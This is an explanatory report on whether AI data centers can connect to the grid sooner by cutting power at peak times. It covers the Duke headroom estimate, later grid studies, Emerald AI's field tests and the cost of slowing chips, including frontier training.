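# Emerald AI and flexible data centers: can AI computing grow faster by using less power at peak times?

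## Why is power a limit on AI computing, and how much could flexible data centers add?

A flexible data center can draw less power from the electricity grid on request by slowing its computing, moving work to another hour or site, or switching temporarily to its own batteries and generators. Few data centers have offered this, because their owners promise customers uninterrupted service and utilities have paid little for cutting back. Interest grew quickly after *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), estimated that the US grid could take on 76 to 126 gigawatts (GW) of new demand without exceeding its past peaks, if the new users accepted brief cuts. Emerald AI, founded by Varun Sivaram in November 2024, sells software that makes such cuts inside AI data centers, and its business case depends on that estimate.

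AI companies care about power limits because connecting a data center to the grid now takes longer than building one. A developer can build a data center in 18 to 24 months, but *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) puts the wait for grid power at three to seven years. Meanwhile, demand is growing. In Construction Dive, Nat Bullard of the research group Halcyon put cloud growth in the year to early 2026 at 28% for Amazon, 40% for Microsoft and 63% for Google, and noted that computers can't serve any of that demand until they have electricity.

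### Why the wait is so long

Before a large new user can draw power, the utility studies how the extra demand would affect the grid, approves the connection and builds whatever the study found missing. The industry calls this process interconnection. The utility focuses on the worst hours of the year, such as during an August heat wave or a January freeze, because the grid has to keep working then too. A data center normally asks for firm service, which promises full power at all times. The utility therefore assumes that the new site will draw full power when everyone else's demand is highest, and counts a 500-megawatt (MW) site as 500 MW of new peak demand.

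Serving that peak may require new wires, new power plants or both. According to Brancucci and colleagues, a new transmission line often takes seven to ten years from plan to operation, though a utility can replace the conductors on an existing line in two or three. For a new power plant in PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, they assume a wait of about five years in the plant's own connection queue. The wait for a transformer also grew, from under a year in 2020 to between two and five years by mid-2024, according to a federal advisory council finding cited by Norris and colleagues.

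Yet much of the existing power equipment sits idle most of the time. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand over a period. Norris and colleagues found load factors between 43% and 61% across the large US grids, with a mean of 53%. Some of the unused capacity isn't always available, since plants close for maintenance and solar panels produce nothing at night, but much of it is real capacity that utilities built for a few extreme days. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power producer Constellation Energy, said in Fortune (2026) that the problem is peak demand rather than supply.

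Under non-firm service, the utility delivers full power in nearly all hours but may curtail the site, or temporarily reduce the power it takes from the grid, under conditions both sides accept beforehand. If planners can count on that reduction, the site adds nothing to the peak and may connect before the utility finishes its upgrades, or without some of them. Utilities and regulators still have to offer such terms, and the grid needs enough spare capacity.

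How much more power AI will need is uncertain. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) reports that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research body, expects US data centers to use 380 to 800 terawatt-hours in 2030 and their combined peak demand to rise by 24 to 71 GW between 2024 and 2030. The consultancy Grid Strategies forecasts a larger increase, according to Energy Central's *U.S. Peak Load Growth to Soar Principally Due to Data Centers*. It expects US peak demand to rise 166 GW by 2030, with data centers responsible for about 90 GW of that. The Energy Central article also gives lower industry estimates of 60 to 65 GW.

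Connection requests for single campuses now reach the scale of a gigawatt, or a million kilowatts (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026, *Shift or curtail?*). If one AI chip takes 2 kW, including its share of cooling, networking and electrical losses, a gigawatt runs about 500,000 chips. The 2 kW is a round number for illustration, and the true value depends on the chip and the building. At 2 kW per chip, EPRI's range of growth corresponds to roughly 12 to 35 million chips, if the new data centers ran nothing else.

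### How the Duke estimate works

Norris and colleagues started with hourly demand from 2016 through 2024 for 22 large US grid operators, called "balancing authorities", which together serve about 95% of the country's peak demand. For each operator, they found the highest hourly demand in summer and in winter over the nine years and treated those two values as limits. They reasoned that planners must be ready to serve at least as much demand as they have served before. For spring and autumn months, they used the limit of a neighboring season.

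They then added an imaginary new load of constant size N to every hour. If existing demand in some hour is D and the seasonal limit is P, the new load has to give up

cut = max(0, D + N − P)

in that hour. The curtailment rate is the energy given up over a year as a share of what the load would use running at full power all year:

curtailment rate = (sum of the hourly cuts) ÷ (N × 8,760)

The team calculated this rate for each of the nine years, averaged the results, and searched for the value of N at which the average equaled a chosen figure, such as 0.25%. They call that N the grid's curtailment-enabled headroom. The national headroom is the sum for all 22 grids.

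If a grid with a limit of 100 GW takes on 10 GW of new load, that load has to cut its use whenever ordinary demand passes 90 GW. If this happens in 60 hours of the year, and the total would otherwise exceed the limit by an average of 3 GW in those hours, the new load gives up 60 × 3 = 180 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At full power all year it would have used 10 × 8,760 = 87,600 GWh, so the curtailment rate is about 0.2%.

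For the real grids, Norris and colleagues obtained these results:

| Curtailment rate | New load the grids could serve | Hours a year with a cut | Mean length of a cut | Hours that keep at least half the new load | Hours that keep at least three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 73 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 155 | 106 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 323 | 224 |
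| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 1,644 | 1,127 |

The 76 GW in the top row is about a tenth of the country's peak demand, and more than EPRI's highest figure for data center growth by 2030. At a rate of 0.5%, PJM has the most room, with 18 GW. MISO, which runs much of the Midwest's grid, has 15 GW, and ERCOT, which covers most of Texas, has 10 GW. Grids with a low load factor in their busiest season tend to have more room relative to their size. California's demand is steadier through its busiest season, and the state could take less.

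Most of the cuts are partial. The new load faces cuts in 85 hours, about 1% of the year, but loses only 0.25% of its energy, so the average cut takes roughly a quarter of the load. The new load keeps at least three quarters of its power in 50 of those hours and at least half in 73. The remaining 12 hours need a cut of more than half.

NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* leaves out this detail. It says the Duke researchers found 100 GW of room if data centers reduce their power by 25% for two hours at a time, less than 200 hours a year. The gigawatts and hours match the 0.5% row of the table, but 25% is only the average cut in that row. The cut has to be deeper than 25% in 71 of the 177 hours, and deeper than 50% in 22 of those 71. A data center that could cut its power by at most 25% would break the limit in all 71 hours.

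The formula also implies that the entire new load has to come off the grid in the hour that set the record, because D equals P in that hour and the cut therefore equals N. Each grid has only two such hours in the nine years, its record summer hour and its record winter hour. They barely change an average over those years, but the data center still has to be able to stop drawing grid power completely when they occur.

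### What the estimate leaves out

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and warn against reading it as the amount that utilities could connect. Their method ignores the transmission lines within each grid and how long power plants need to start, change their output and stay off between runs. As solar and wind grow, the hours of greatest risk coincide less with the hours of highest demand, so a limit based on past peaks may miss some high-risk hours.

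The missing lines are probably the most serious of these omissions. Operators run a network so that any one line or plant can fail without overloading the rest. A line may therefore have no spare capacity even when it carries only about half its rated power. *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026) describes a line rated at 600 MW that carries 336 MW, or 56%. It can't take more because, if another line failed, a further 264 MW would shift onto it, bringing it to its limit.

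Other simplifications make the estimate cautious. Grid operators keep more generating capacity than their record peak requires, and the Duke method assumes the new load can use none of that reserve. It is unclear how much of the reserve is spare, because it exists to cover plant failures and extreme weather. The method also assumes that the new load would draw full power every hour if it were not curtailed, which few data centers do.

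### Later studies of the headroom

Brancucci and colleagues, from the software companies Camus and encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab, included transmission lines in their analysis. They obtained the network model of one PJM utility and added a 500 MW data center at six real candidate sites, one at a time. They simulated every hour of a year and checked whether the network could keep working after losing a line or power plant. Google paid for the work and reviewed it before publication, and Sivaram of Emerald AI was among the outside contributors who commented on it.

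Two of the six sites could take the full 500 MW without overloading any line. The other four could get 154 to 326 MW as firm service, and the rest in all but 7 to 35 hours a year. At the worst site, one cut lasted 16 hours and the largest was 281 MW, more than half of the site's rated power. Generation shortages added about 32 hours a year at every site, in two or three spells of extreme weather. The total of 32 to 67 hours is comparable to Duke's 85 and comes from a much more detailed model.

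The saving of three to five years depends on the study's assumptions that a data center takes two years to build and major grid works take five to seven. It also requires the data center to buy or build generating capacity for its firm share. Some of the spare grid capacity is shared between sites. When the team added all six at once, at 700 MW each, the hours of cuts due to transmission ranged from 4 to 166, probably because congestion is concentrated on a few lines.

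In a June 2026 analysis in the trade outlet Utility Dive, Muthiah and Parmar of the consultancy ICF expect PJM as a whole to gain 16.2 GW of dependable generating capacity by 2030. That is enough for about 13.5 GW of new firm load, but PJM forecasts about 30 GW of new demand. Muthiah and Parmar calculate that PJM could in theory absorb another 30 GW beyond the 13.5 GW if the additional load is flexible. The flexible users would face about 80 hours of cuts a year on average and more than 300 to 400 hours in extreme conditions, not counting any cuts that local lines might require.

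That estimate is higher than the Duke figures for PJM, which reach only 24 GW even at a 1% rate, and the article, an opinion piece, gives too little detail about the model to explain the gap. The article also reports that PJM's capacity auction for 2027/28 cleared with a shortage, so the reserve that the Duke method left untouched provides little margin there.

Johnson and colleagues, two of whom work at EPRI, ran the most thorough national test so far. They held US generation and storage at the 2024 level of about 1,240 GW, divided the country into 16 regions, and used a model to place 10 to 150 GW of constant new load where it would need the fewest cuts. The first 10 GW needed no cuts, largely because batteries in California, Texas and the southern Mountain states could shift their output to the hour when supply was tightest. The cuts came to 0.2% of the new load's energy at 75 GW, 0.5%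 at 100 GW and 0.9% at 125 GW. Duke's curve is almost the same, though its method is far simpler.

However, developers do not build where the model places data centers. EPRI's medium forecast is for 49 GW of new peak data center demand by 2030. Based on announced projects, about 13 GW of that would be in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, compared with less than 4 GW in the model's placement. If data centers were built where developers have announced them and no new power plants were added, those in the South Atlantic would lose about 2% of their energy, with power cut in more than 550 hours a year. Six of the 16 regions would exceed a curtailment rate of 0.1%, compared with none under the model's placement.

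Johnson and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds because the model has no transmission lines within regions and only one year of weather. An industry alliance including Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA advertises 100 GW nationally, but they think only about half of that is usable, based on what data centers could practically tolerate. In their model, the grid can serve the full 100 GW if data centers cut their power use in 146 hours of the year, on average across the regions. One region has a single cut lasting 43 hours.

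Moving computing between sites could ease the mismatch between where power is available and where data centers need it. In Khanal and colleagues' planning model of PJM, letting data centers shift computing between zones lowered total system cost by 6% in 2028 and 19% in 2038. Curtailment, or cutting power use, was less valuable once they limited how deep and how long each cut could be.

Johnson and colleagues found that adding 50 GW would require cuts in only about 16 hours a year, never more than eight in a row, but in 14 of the 16 regions at least one of those hours required a cut of more than 90%. As in the Duke formula, total demand may not rise above the old peak, so the added load must fall almost to zero when other demand reaches that peak. Duke's average spreads the record hour over nine years, while Johnson and colleagues set their limit by 2024 alone, so the peak hour falls within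 the year they studied. A site can make such a deep cut by shutting down, or by running on batteries or generators that would otherwise sit nearly idle. Slowing computing has not come close to a 90% cut on its own. In the demonstration that Johnson and colleagues cite, a working AI data center cut its power use by 25% for three hours.

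## How does Emerald AI cut a data center's power, and what have its tests shown?

The 25% cut came from Emerald AI's first field test, in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. Emerald has since completed four more tests and, in 2026, started adjusting the power of a whole data center. Its staff wrote the main accounts of this work, usually with the utilities and technology companies that took part. One of those companies, NVIDIA, supplied the chips and is an investor in Emerald.

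### What Emerald sells

Sivaram is a physicist who had worked in the US State Department and at the renewable energy company Ørsted. He told Blum (2026), in *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass*, that he started Emerald because he thought the industry couldn't build power plants and lines fast enough for AI. Emerald's chief scientist, Boston University professor Ayse Coskun, had earlier studied demand response on conventional computing clusters. In demand response, users cut consumption when the grid is strained.

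Emerald's valuation has risen quickly. In February 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put it at roughly $250 million in a planned $25 million round. In August, Emerald raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion (Dina, 2026, *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*). The investment firms Energize Capital and DCVC led that round, with backers including Siemens, GE Vernova, the German power company RWE and In-Q-Tel, a venture fund with ties to the CIA. Emerald's total funding now exceeds $220 million. Its alliance with Google and NVIDIA followed in September (Harder, 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*).

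Customers mainly want a larger or faster grid connection. Sivaram told the energy podcast Volts in August 2026 that a data center with 50 MW might get another 25 MW immediately, instead of waiting ten years, if it agrees to be flexible with the added power. Utilities and electricity markets also pay users to cut consumption, but Sivaram called those payments far less lucrative. Emerald signs contracts with utilities, data center operators, cloud providers and AI companies.

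Cutting a data center's power requires several companies to cooperate at once. The company that owns the building may hold the grid connection, while a cloud provider runs the chips and rents them to an AI company, which serves its own customers. The owner has promised to cut power but may not know which computing jobs can wait. Sivaram told Latitude Media that this problem is "wickedly complicated", and Emerald makes separate software modules for the different parties.

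### From a grid request to slower chips

A request from the grid specifies how much notice the data center gets, how far its power must fall, how long it must stay down, and how quickly it may fall and rise again. Emerald Conductor, the company's software, compares the request with the jobs running at the time.

Customers give each job a tag that shows how much delay its user will accept. In Phoenix the tags had four levels, which allowed a job to lose none of its speed, or up to 10%, 25% or 50%, averaged over three to six hours. A job with a 50% tag could stop for three hours of a six-hour period. Emerald's commercial tags also record whether Conductor may slow, pause or move a job, because a job may work with one of these and not another. For instance, a benchmarking run gives misleading results on a slowed chip.

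Conductor then uses a simulator to predict each job's power use and speed under different settings. It looks for a combination of settings that brings total power below the target without slowing any job more than its tag allows. In Phoenix, the simulator's typical error was about 4.5% of the cluster's average power.

The software can choose among several ways of cutting power:

- **Power caps.** Conductor sets a limit on a chip's power draw, and the chip lowers its voltage and clock speed to stay within it. This takes effect almost at once, and many jobs lose only a little speed under a mild cap.
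- **Pausing.** A training job saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of its progress, and stops. This cuts power steeply, and the job can later resume from the same point.
- **Using fewer chips.** The job saves a checkpoint and restarts on part of its former hardware.
- **Moving work.** Another data center takes over some of the computing, usually inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.
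- **Batteries and generators.** These supply part of the site's power, so the site draws less from the grid while the chips keep running.

The choice also depends on how the customer wants to spread the disruption across jobs. In Phoenix, one policy paused the most flexible jobs first, which affected the fewest jobs. Another slowed all jobs according to their tags, and gave the best average speed when it used power caps alone. With batteries or generators on site, Conductor would normally use the cheapest option first. Shayle Kann, whose firm Energy Impact Partners led Emerald's March 2026 funding round, expects that to be delaying jobs that can easily wait. Sivaram added that slowing some less flexible jobs may cost more than running a battery.

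When some jobs can't slow down, the others must cut more power. The Phoenix cluster had 32 servers with eight chips each, and in one of its four job mixes, 14 servers ran inference that Conductor could not slow down. If all servers draw equal power, the other 18 would have to cut theirs by 44% to reduce the whole cluster's power by 25%. In a mix with only six protected servers, the rest would have to cut theirs by 31%.

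### Phoenix: a planned cut on a small cluster

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the Phoenix test and was later published in *Nature Energy*. The team included staff from Emerald, NVIDIA, EPRI and the local utility, Salt River Project. They ran training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference on 256 NVIDIA A100 chips in an Oracle data center, using models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

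Salt River Project and a second utility, Arizona Public Service, required the cluster to cut its power by 25% over 15 minutes, hold it there for three hours and return over another 15 minutes without rising above its earlier level. A surge at the end could create a new peak just as the old one passed. On May 1 Conductor met the target by pausing some jobs and taking chips away from others. On May 3 it used power caps and pauses. The team also replayed a California power emergency from August 2020, with a 15% cut followed by a further 10%. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, Conductor met every power target and kept every job within its limit.

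Prediction was easier in the test than it would be in ordinary operation, because the team had measured how each job's speed changed with power before the experiments and had used grid forecasts to choose the event times. In slides for an August 2025 webinar, Emerald AI (2025) deferred a full data link to the utility to later demonstrations.

Colangelo and colleagues measured only the chips' power, while a utility cares about the whole site's. For example, if the chips took 60% of a site's power and nothing else changed, cutting chip power by 25% would lower the site's draw by only 15%. Cooling should also use less power as the chips produce less heat, but the site-wide cut could still be smaller than the headline 25%.

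The same power cap also slowed some jobs more than others. All of them slowed only modestly at caps near the chip's normal limit of 400 watts, and more sharply at lower caps. In the middle of the range, pre-training, which builds a new model from scratch, slowed noticeably more than fine-tuning or inference. The pre-training jobs in these tests were tiny compared with frontier training, which Sivaram considers the work least suited to Conductor.

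### London: requests without warning

Emerald's London test in December 2025 addressed several of these weaknesses. It used 96 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell Ultra chips, drawing about 130 kW, at a data center of the cloud company Nebius. Over five days, EPRI and National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, sent 22 requests through an online portal, some with no notice. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Conductor met all of the more than 200 power targets in those requests. NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity* calls these targets "200 simulated grid events", but there were only 22 events, most with several targets.

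Conductor had no advance information about which jobs would start or finish during a cut. A scheduler picked jobs at random and launched a new one whenever chips became free, often several times an hour. As jobs ran, Conductor learned how different kinds responded to caps and pauses. The team also checked its chip readings against meters on the server racks, which covered processors, storage and networking as well as the AI chips, but not the building's cooling.

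One surprise request simulated a British emergency of August 2019, when two power stations lost 1.38 GW within seconds and the grid automatically disconnected about 1.1 million customers. The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. That is probably too slow to stop the first drop in grid frequency after such a failure, but Williams and colleagues compare it to the speed of some reserve and emergency programs. In another surprise test, the cluster cut its power by 40% in a little over a minute.

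Other requests lasted between two and ten hours. The longest cut for which the partners published a power trace was 10% deep, according to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026). The highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal speed in the ten-hour test. This result doesn't show how much speed they would keep in a cut of 30% or 40%, or how much speed the lower-priority jobs lost.

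The jobs were mostly fine-tuning runs on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with some batch inference. Such work is well suited to slowing and pausing because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. A data center running mostly chatbots or coding agents would have fewer jobs to delay and would have to rely more on moving requests elsewhere.

### Virginia to Chicago: moving inference

Williams and colleagues tested that option with two Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. Each had 80 NVIDIA H100 chips and drew up to about 60 kW. Both ran the same 32-billion-parameter language model, and a load balancer routed each request based on how quickly the clusters were responding.

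The team limited every chip in Ashburn to 375 watts, lowering the cluster's power over 15 minutes and holding it down for three hours. As Ashburn slowed, the load balancer sent about 10% of its traffic to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for an answer's first token (a piece of text) grew by about 30 milliseconds. In Chicago, the wait rose briefly, then fell once the system brought more chips into use.

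Few users would notice 30 milliseconds. However, what the paper calls "live inference traffic" came from an NVIDIA benchmarking tool that kept the load constant. Real demand changes from minute to minute and may peak in both cities at once. Chicago also had spare chips and power. A company that runs all its chips near their limit would have to keep some capacity free or slow less urgent jobs at the second site to make room for the work. The grid there must also be able to carry the extra load.

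### Faults in Oregon and the first larger sites

The fifth test took place in Hillsboro, Oregon, with the utility Portland General Electric, on 144 chips drawing about 250 kW. Emerald AI reported in March 2026 that the cluster cut its power by 20% during simulated freezing rain, and by at least 25% for six hours or more on three consecutive days in a replay of the June 2021 heat wave. The cluster also responded to a 24-hour emergency and to electricity prices from the California market.

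Emerald published a report on what went wrong in Hillsboro, and David Roberts, the host of Volts, asked Sivaram about it. Conductor could not reach, measure or control some of the servers, so it had to assume they were drawing full power and cut the others more to be sure of meeting the target. Large cuts also required messages to many servers at once, which congested the control network. In one of the five tests (Sivaram did not say which), power readings arrived only every 15 minutes. That was too slow to correct a mistake during a one-minute emergency response, so the software had to rely on its predictions.

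These faults are ordinary engineering problems, but they could become more serious at scale. If Conductor loses contact with 5% of the servers at a 100 MW site, and all the servers draw equal power, it loses control of about 5 MW. The remaining servers can make up for that in a 25% cut, but they have less room to do so in a 60% cut.

Roberts also said that NVIDIA had judged the jobs' performance acceptable in the test, while Emerald acknowledged in a white paper that nobody had measured changes in speed, delay or completion time. Sivaram answered by citing measurements from London and the Virginia test. Those are useful, but they come from different chips and jobs.

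By August 2026, Emerald was controlling a whole data center of several megawatts, which Sivaram did not name. During the first event there, power use briefly rose above the limit the utility had requested. Sivaram said the team fixed the problem, and the site later completed a 24-hour event. A short overshoot does little harm in a trial, but it may matter if the utility is counting on the cut to keep a line from overloading.

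Two other projects could provide better evidence. In Santa Clara, California, Emerald is working with the city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, on a pilot to adjust an NVIDIA data center's power use and free more power for the area. NVIDIA has announced the pilot, but its account of Emerald's work gives no results.

The larger project is Aurora, a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, which Emerald and NVIDIA are developing with the data center company Digital Realty, EPRI and PJM. In June 2026 slides, Emerald AI said Aurora would have about 25,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips and launch in the second half of the year. In late August it was still due to open later in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026). If the 96 MW covers everything on site, each chip accounts for about 3.8 kW, and a gigawatt of such data centers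 would run about 260,000 chips.

Aurora will be nearly 400 times as large as the Hillsboro cluster. Conductor will have to coordinate the building's cooling and electrical equipment as well as thousands of chips. A test there can measure the power the whole site draws from the grid, which is what matters to a utility.

### Are the cuts deep enough?

Emerald has shown that software can cut power quickly and hold the cut for hours. Its deepest cuts, however, have generally been shorter than its shallow ones:

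| Cut in power | How long it lasted | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Reached in a little over a minute | London |
| 35% | 30 minutes | London |
| 30% or more | 2 to 3 hours | London |
| 25% | 3 hours | Phoenix |
| 25% or more | At least 6 hours on each of three days | Hillsboro |
| 10% | About 10 hours | London |

Emerald's announcement gives no depth for the 24-hour event in Hillsboro.

Colangelo and colleagues interpret the Duke study much as NVIDIA does, to mean that data centers would need to cut power by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year. They describe 200 hours as "far less than 1% of the time", but it is 2.3% of a year. They may have confused time with energy, because a 25% cut for 200 hours would reduce a year's energy use at full power by about 0.6% (0.25 × 200 ÷ 8,760).

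Treating the average cut as the deepest one is a more serious problem. Even for Duke's smaller figure of 76 GW, a data center that could cut its power use by at most 25% would fall short in 35 of the 85 hours that require cuts, and one that could cut at most 50% would fall short in 12.

Software may be able to cut power by more than it has in the field tests. A March 2026 paper by Coskun and two coauthors, which Sivaram described to Latitude Media, found that power could be cut by 18% to 55% across a range of AI workloads. A site running only the most flexible of these could cut enough power for most of the hours in the Duke estimate, though real sites will usually run a mixture. Pausing every job would cut power further, but the data center would then be close to shutting down, and customers with urgent work would have to go elsewhere.

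Batteries or generators can cover the part of a cut that slower computing can't. Suppose a 100 MW data center can shed 25 MW by slowing its computing. In an hour that requires a 60% cut, it needs another 35 MW from its own equipment. In the record hour, when the whole load must come off the grid, it needs 75 MW. Sivaram's preferred design pairs a two-hour battery for part of the site with software that provides most of the reduction. That could suit the many shallow cuts, but in the few deepest hours the batteries and generators would have to provide most of the reduction.

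## What does slowing the chips cost, and can frontier training do it?

When a data center slows its chips, it saves electricity but loses computing that is worth far more. Skeptics therefore expect most AI data centers to keep running at full power. Chips are the main expense, and the owner has already bought them when a request to cut power arrives. The chips also lose value quickly, because each new generation does more computing with the same power.

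Royal (2026), in *The Flexibility Illusion*, estimates the highest electricity price at which computing would still be profitable: over $50,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for inference on frontier models, about $8,000 for mid-tier inference, and $6,350 on average. Aluminum smelters and other heavy industry cut back at $60 to $160 per MWh. If Royal is right, data centers will only ever reduce power for a small amount of low-value work, such as batch training and internal analytics. In Royal's example, a 500 MW data center offers to cut 50 MW but keeps drawing the other 450 MW at any plausible price.

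Companies that rent data center space to others can offer even less flexibility. They don't know which of their tenants' jobs can wait, and they often guarantee 99.99% uptime, which allows less than one hour of interruption a year. The Duke estimate relies on cutting power use during 85 hours a year, though most of those cuts are partial.

Royal's prices probably overstate what a brief power reduction costs. At 500 chips per megawatt, $50,000 per MWh implies that each chip earns $100 an hour, yet a company can rent an NVIDIA H100 for about $3 an hour. The rental price is a better guide to the loss as long as other providers have spare chips, because the company can often replace the lost hours by renting. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) treats the rental price as a minimum for what a chip earns, since a company that earned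 less from its own chips would do better to rent them out.

### The price of a lost megawatt-hour

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If, for illustration, a chip rents for $3 an hour and a megawatt powers 500 chips, each lost megawatt-hour of computing costs $1,500. A year's delay in getting power for a megawatt of chips loses 8,760 hours of computing, worth about $13 million.

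| Curtailment rate | Full-power hours lost per year | Lost computing per MW per year | Years of cuts that cost as much as a one-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | $33,000 | 400 |
| 1% | 88 | $131,000 | 100 |
| 2% | 175 | $263,000 | 50 |
| 5% | 438 | $657,000 | 20 |

Flexibility is therefore worth its cost if it brings power even a few months earlier. The dollar amounts are rough. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, an H100 draws only about 1.3 kW, including cooling. Using that figure would raise the cost of a lost megawatt-hour to about $2,300, but it would raise the cost of waiting by the same proportion.

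A more important weakness is that the $13 million is revenue, and a company that hasn't bought its chips yet doesn't pay for them while it waits. If only a tenth of the revenue were profit, a year's wait would cost $1.3 million per megawatt. That is still 40 times the annual loss at a 0.25% curtailment rate, but only twice the loss at 5%.

Profits could shrink if rental prices fall. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rentals became more expensive during 2026 while the price of AI output fell. More recently, sellers have had trouble selling servers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

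To estimate the value of getting power sooner, Newkirk and colleagues added the rental value of idle chips to the cost of each way to power a data center. The grid was generally cheapest before this addition, but with chips valued at $2.40 per hour, an off-grid system of solar panels and batteries, which takes about two years to build, was cheapest in 85% of US locations. At $1.61 per chip-hour, that system would still be cheaper than a slower grid connection in half of the locations. They did not include a flexible grid connection, which might combine the speed of the off-grid system with the lower price of grid power.

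They also found that for a data center running on its own solar power, raising uptime from 90% to 99% usually pays for itself in extra computing, but raising it further to 99.9% never does. An owner who stops at 99% accepts up to 88 hours a year without full power, about as many as in Duke's 76 GW case.

### Why a connected site may refuse to slow down

Once the site is connected, it has already secured its early start, so every further cut only loses money. A payment for cutting back would have to exceed about $1,500 per MWh to cover the loss. Isaac Barrow of Portland General Electric told Utility Dive that ordinary bill credits are too small to guarantee that AI data centers will reduce such lucrative work. Savings on electricity are smaller still. In a simulation from *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026), coordinating computing across a fleet saved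 about $2.50 per MWh consumed. Utilities that rely on the cuts will therefore need penalties or direct control over the site's power.

Customers who could tolerate a delay have no reason to offer one either. According to *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026), most contracts charge nearly the same price per chip-hour or per token whatever the state of the grid. The paper proposes a computing price that rises when power is scarce, so that customers with less urgent work would choose to wait.

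The economist Severin Borenstein, whose argument appears in Energy Central's *Can data centers flex their demand*, suspects that running a data center at 100% isn't worth the full cost of supplying it in the most expensive hours. If the plants and lines for one more megawatt of peak demand cost $150,000 a year, and the data center needs them for the equivalent of 22 full-power hours a year, each of those megawatt-hours costs about $6,800. Slowing the chips would then be cheaper, even at $1,500 per megawatt-hour, but the owner has little reason to do so if other customers pay for the new equipment.

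### Lost power and lost work

Cutting a chip's power can reduce its computing by a smaller percentage. In the multi-site simulation, a chip limited to 46% of its rated power took about 1.2 times as long to run inference. If it would otherwise have drawn full power, the 54% power cut reduced its work by only about 17%. The loss per megawatt-hour saved then falls from $1,500 to about $460, although users wait longer for answers.

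Pausing has the opposite effect, because idle chips still draw power. In *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage*, Lu and Xu (2026) assume that idle equipment draws 20% to 30% of its peak power, depending on the work it was doing. If a paused job saves only 70% of its power, each megawatt-hour saved costs about $2,100. Some hours also require cuts of 90% or more, which pausing can't provide unless the operator switches the machines off.

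Some of the lost work may only be delayed, since a site with spare chips can catch up overnight. A site that already runs every chip around the clock has no free hours to catch up.

### Can frontier training slow down?

In frontier training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then exchange corrections to the model before starting the next step. Every group of chips therefore has to wait for the slowest group. If a run spans five equal sites and one slows by 20%, the whole run slows by 20%.

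This makes local cuts expensive. Suppose each of the five sites draws 100 MW, and power falls in proportion to speed. Slowing the whole run by 20% gives the strained grid 20 MW of relief, but the run loses as much computing as one 100 MW site provides. Each megawatt-hour saved on the strained grid costs $7,500.

Synchronization is also why Sivaram thinks frontier training is probably the work least suited to his software. On Volts in August 2026, he said the largest runs are often spread across many data centers and that Emerald would probably rather not work on them yet.

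In principle, engineers could reduce the loss by giving the slowed site a smaller share of each step's data, so that all five sites finish together. The run would then lose only 4% of its speed, although changing the shares mid-run may be difficult. If the run occupies a single site, the operator can put the same power cap on every chip, so that none waits for another. The run still slows, and in Phoenix the small pre-training jobs lost more speed under mid-range caps than other work did.

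The simplest method is to save a checkpoint and stop the run. Large runs already save checkpoints regularly to protect against hardware failures. Duke's 85 hours of cuts a year, averaging 1.7 hours each, amount to about 50 cuts. If the run stopped for each one and lost another half hour to saving, restarting and repeating unsaved steps, it would lose about 110 hours a year, or 1.3% of its time. That would cost $165,000 per megawatt. If all 50 cuts fell within one training run, they would delay the model by four and a half days. A laboratory in a close race would dislike that, but waiting a year for power would be much worse.

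Anuja Ratnayake, who leads EPRI's work on flexible data centers, told Utility Dive that a one-gigawatt site would cause other problems on the grid if it went offline instantly. The operator would have to lower the power gradually before pausing the training run.

Lu and Xu simulated a gigawatt-scale site that protects its frontier training by slowing other work first. Its computers draw up to 1,100 MW, with 550 MW for frontier training, 220 MW for smaller training and batch jobs, and 330 MW for inference. A battery can supply 200 MW and store 300 MWh. They connected the site to a standard 39-node test network, lowered the network's line capacity to create congestion, and used demand and price data from New South Wales in Australia. A control program trained on six months of data learned to predict when the grid operator would refuse part of the site's power request.

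Over the test week in February 2024, frontier training completed 98.1% of its planned work, and batch jobs completed 88.9% of theirs. The plan was for 94% of full speed, so frontier training did about 92% of the work it could have done without limits. It averaged 81% of full speed when grid demand was high, and fell to about 30% at its slowest.

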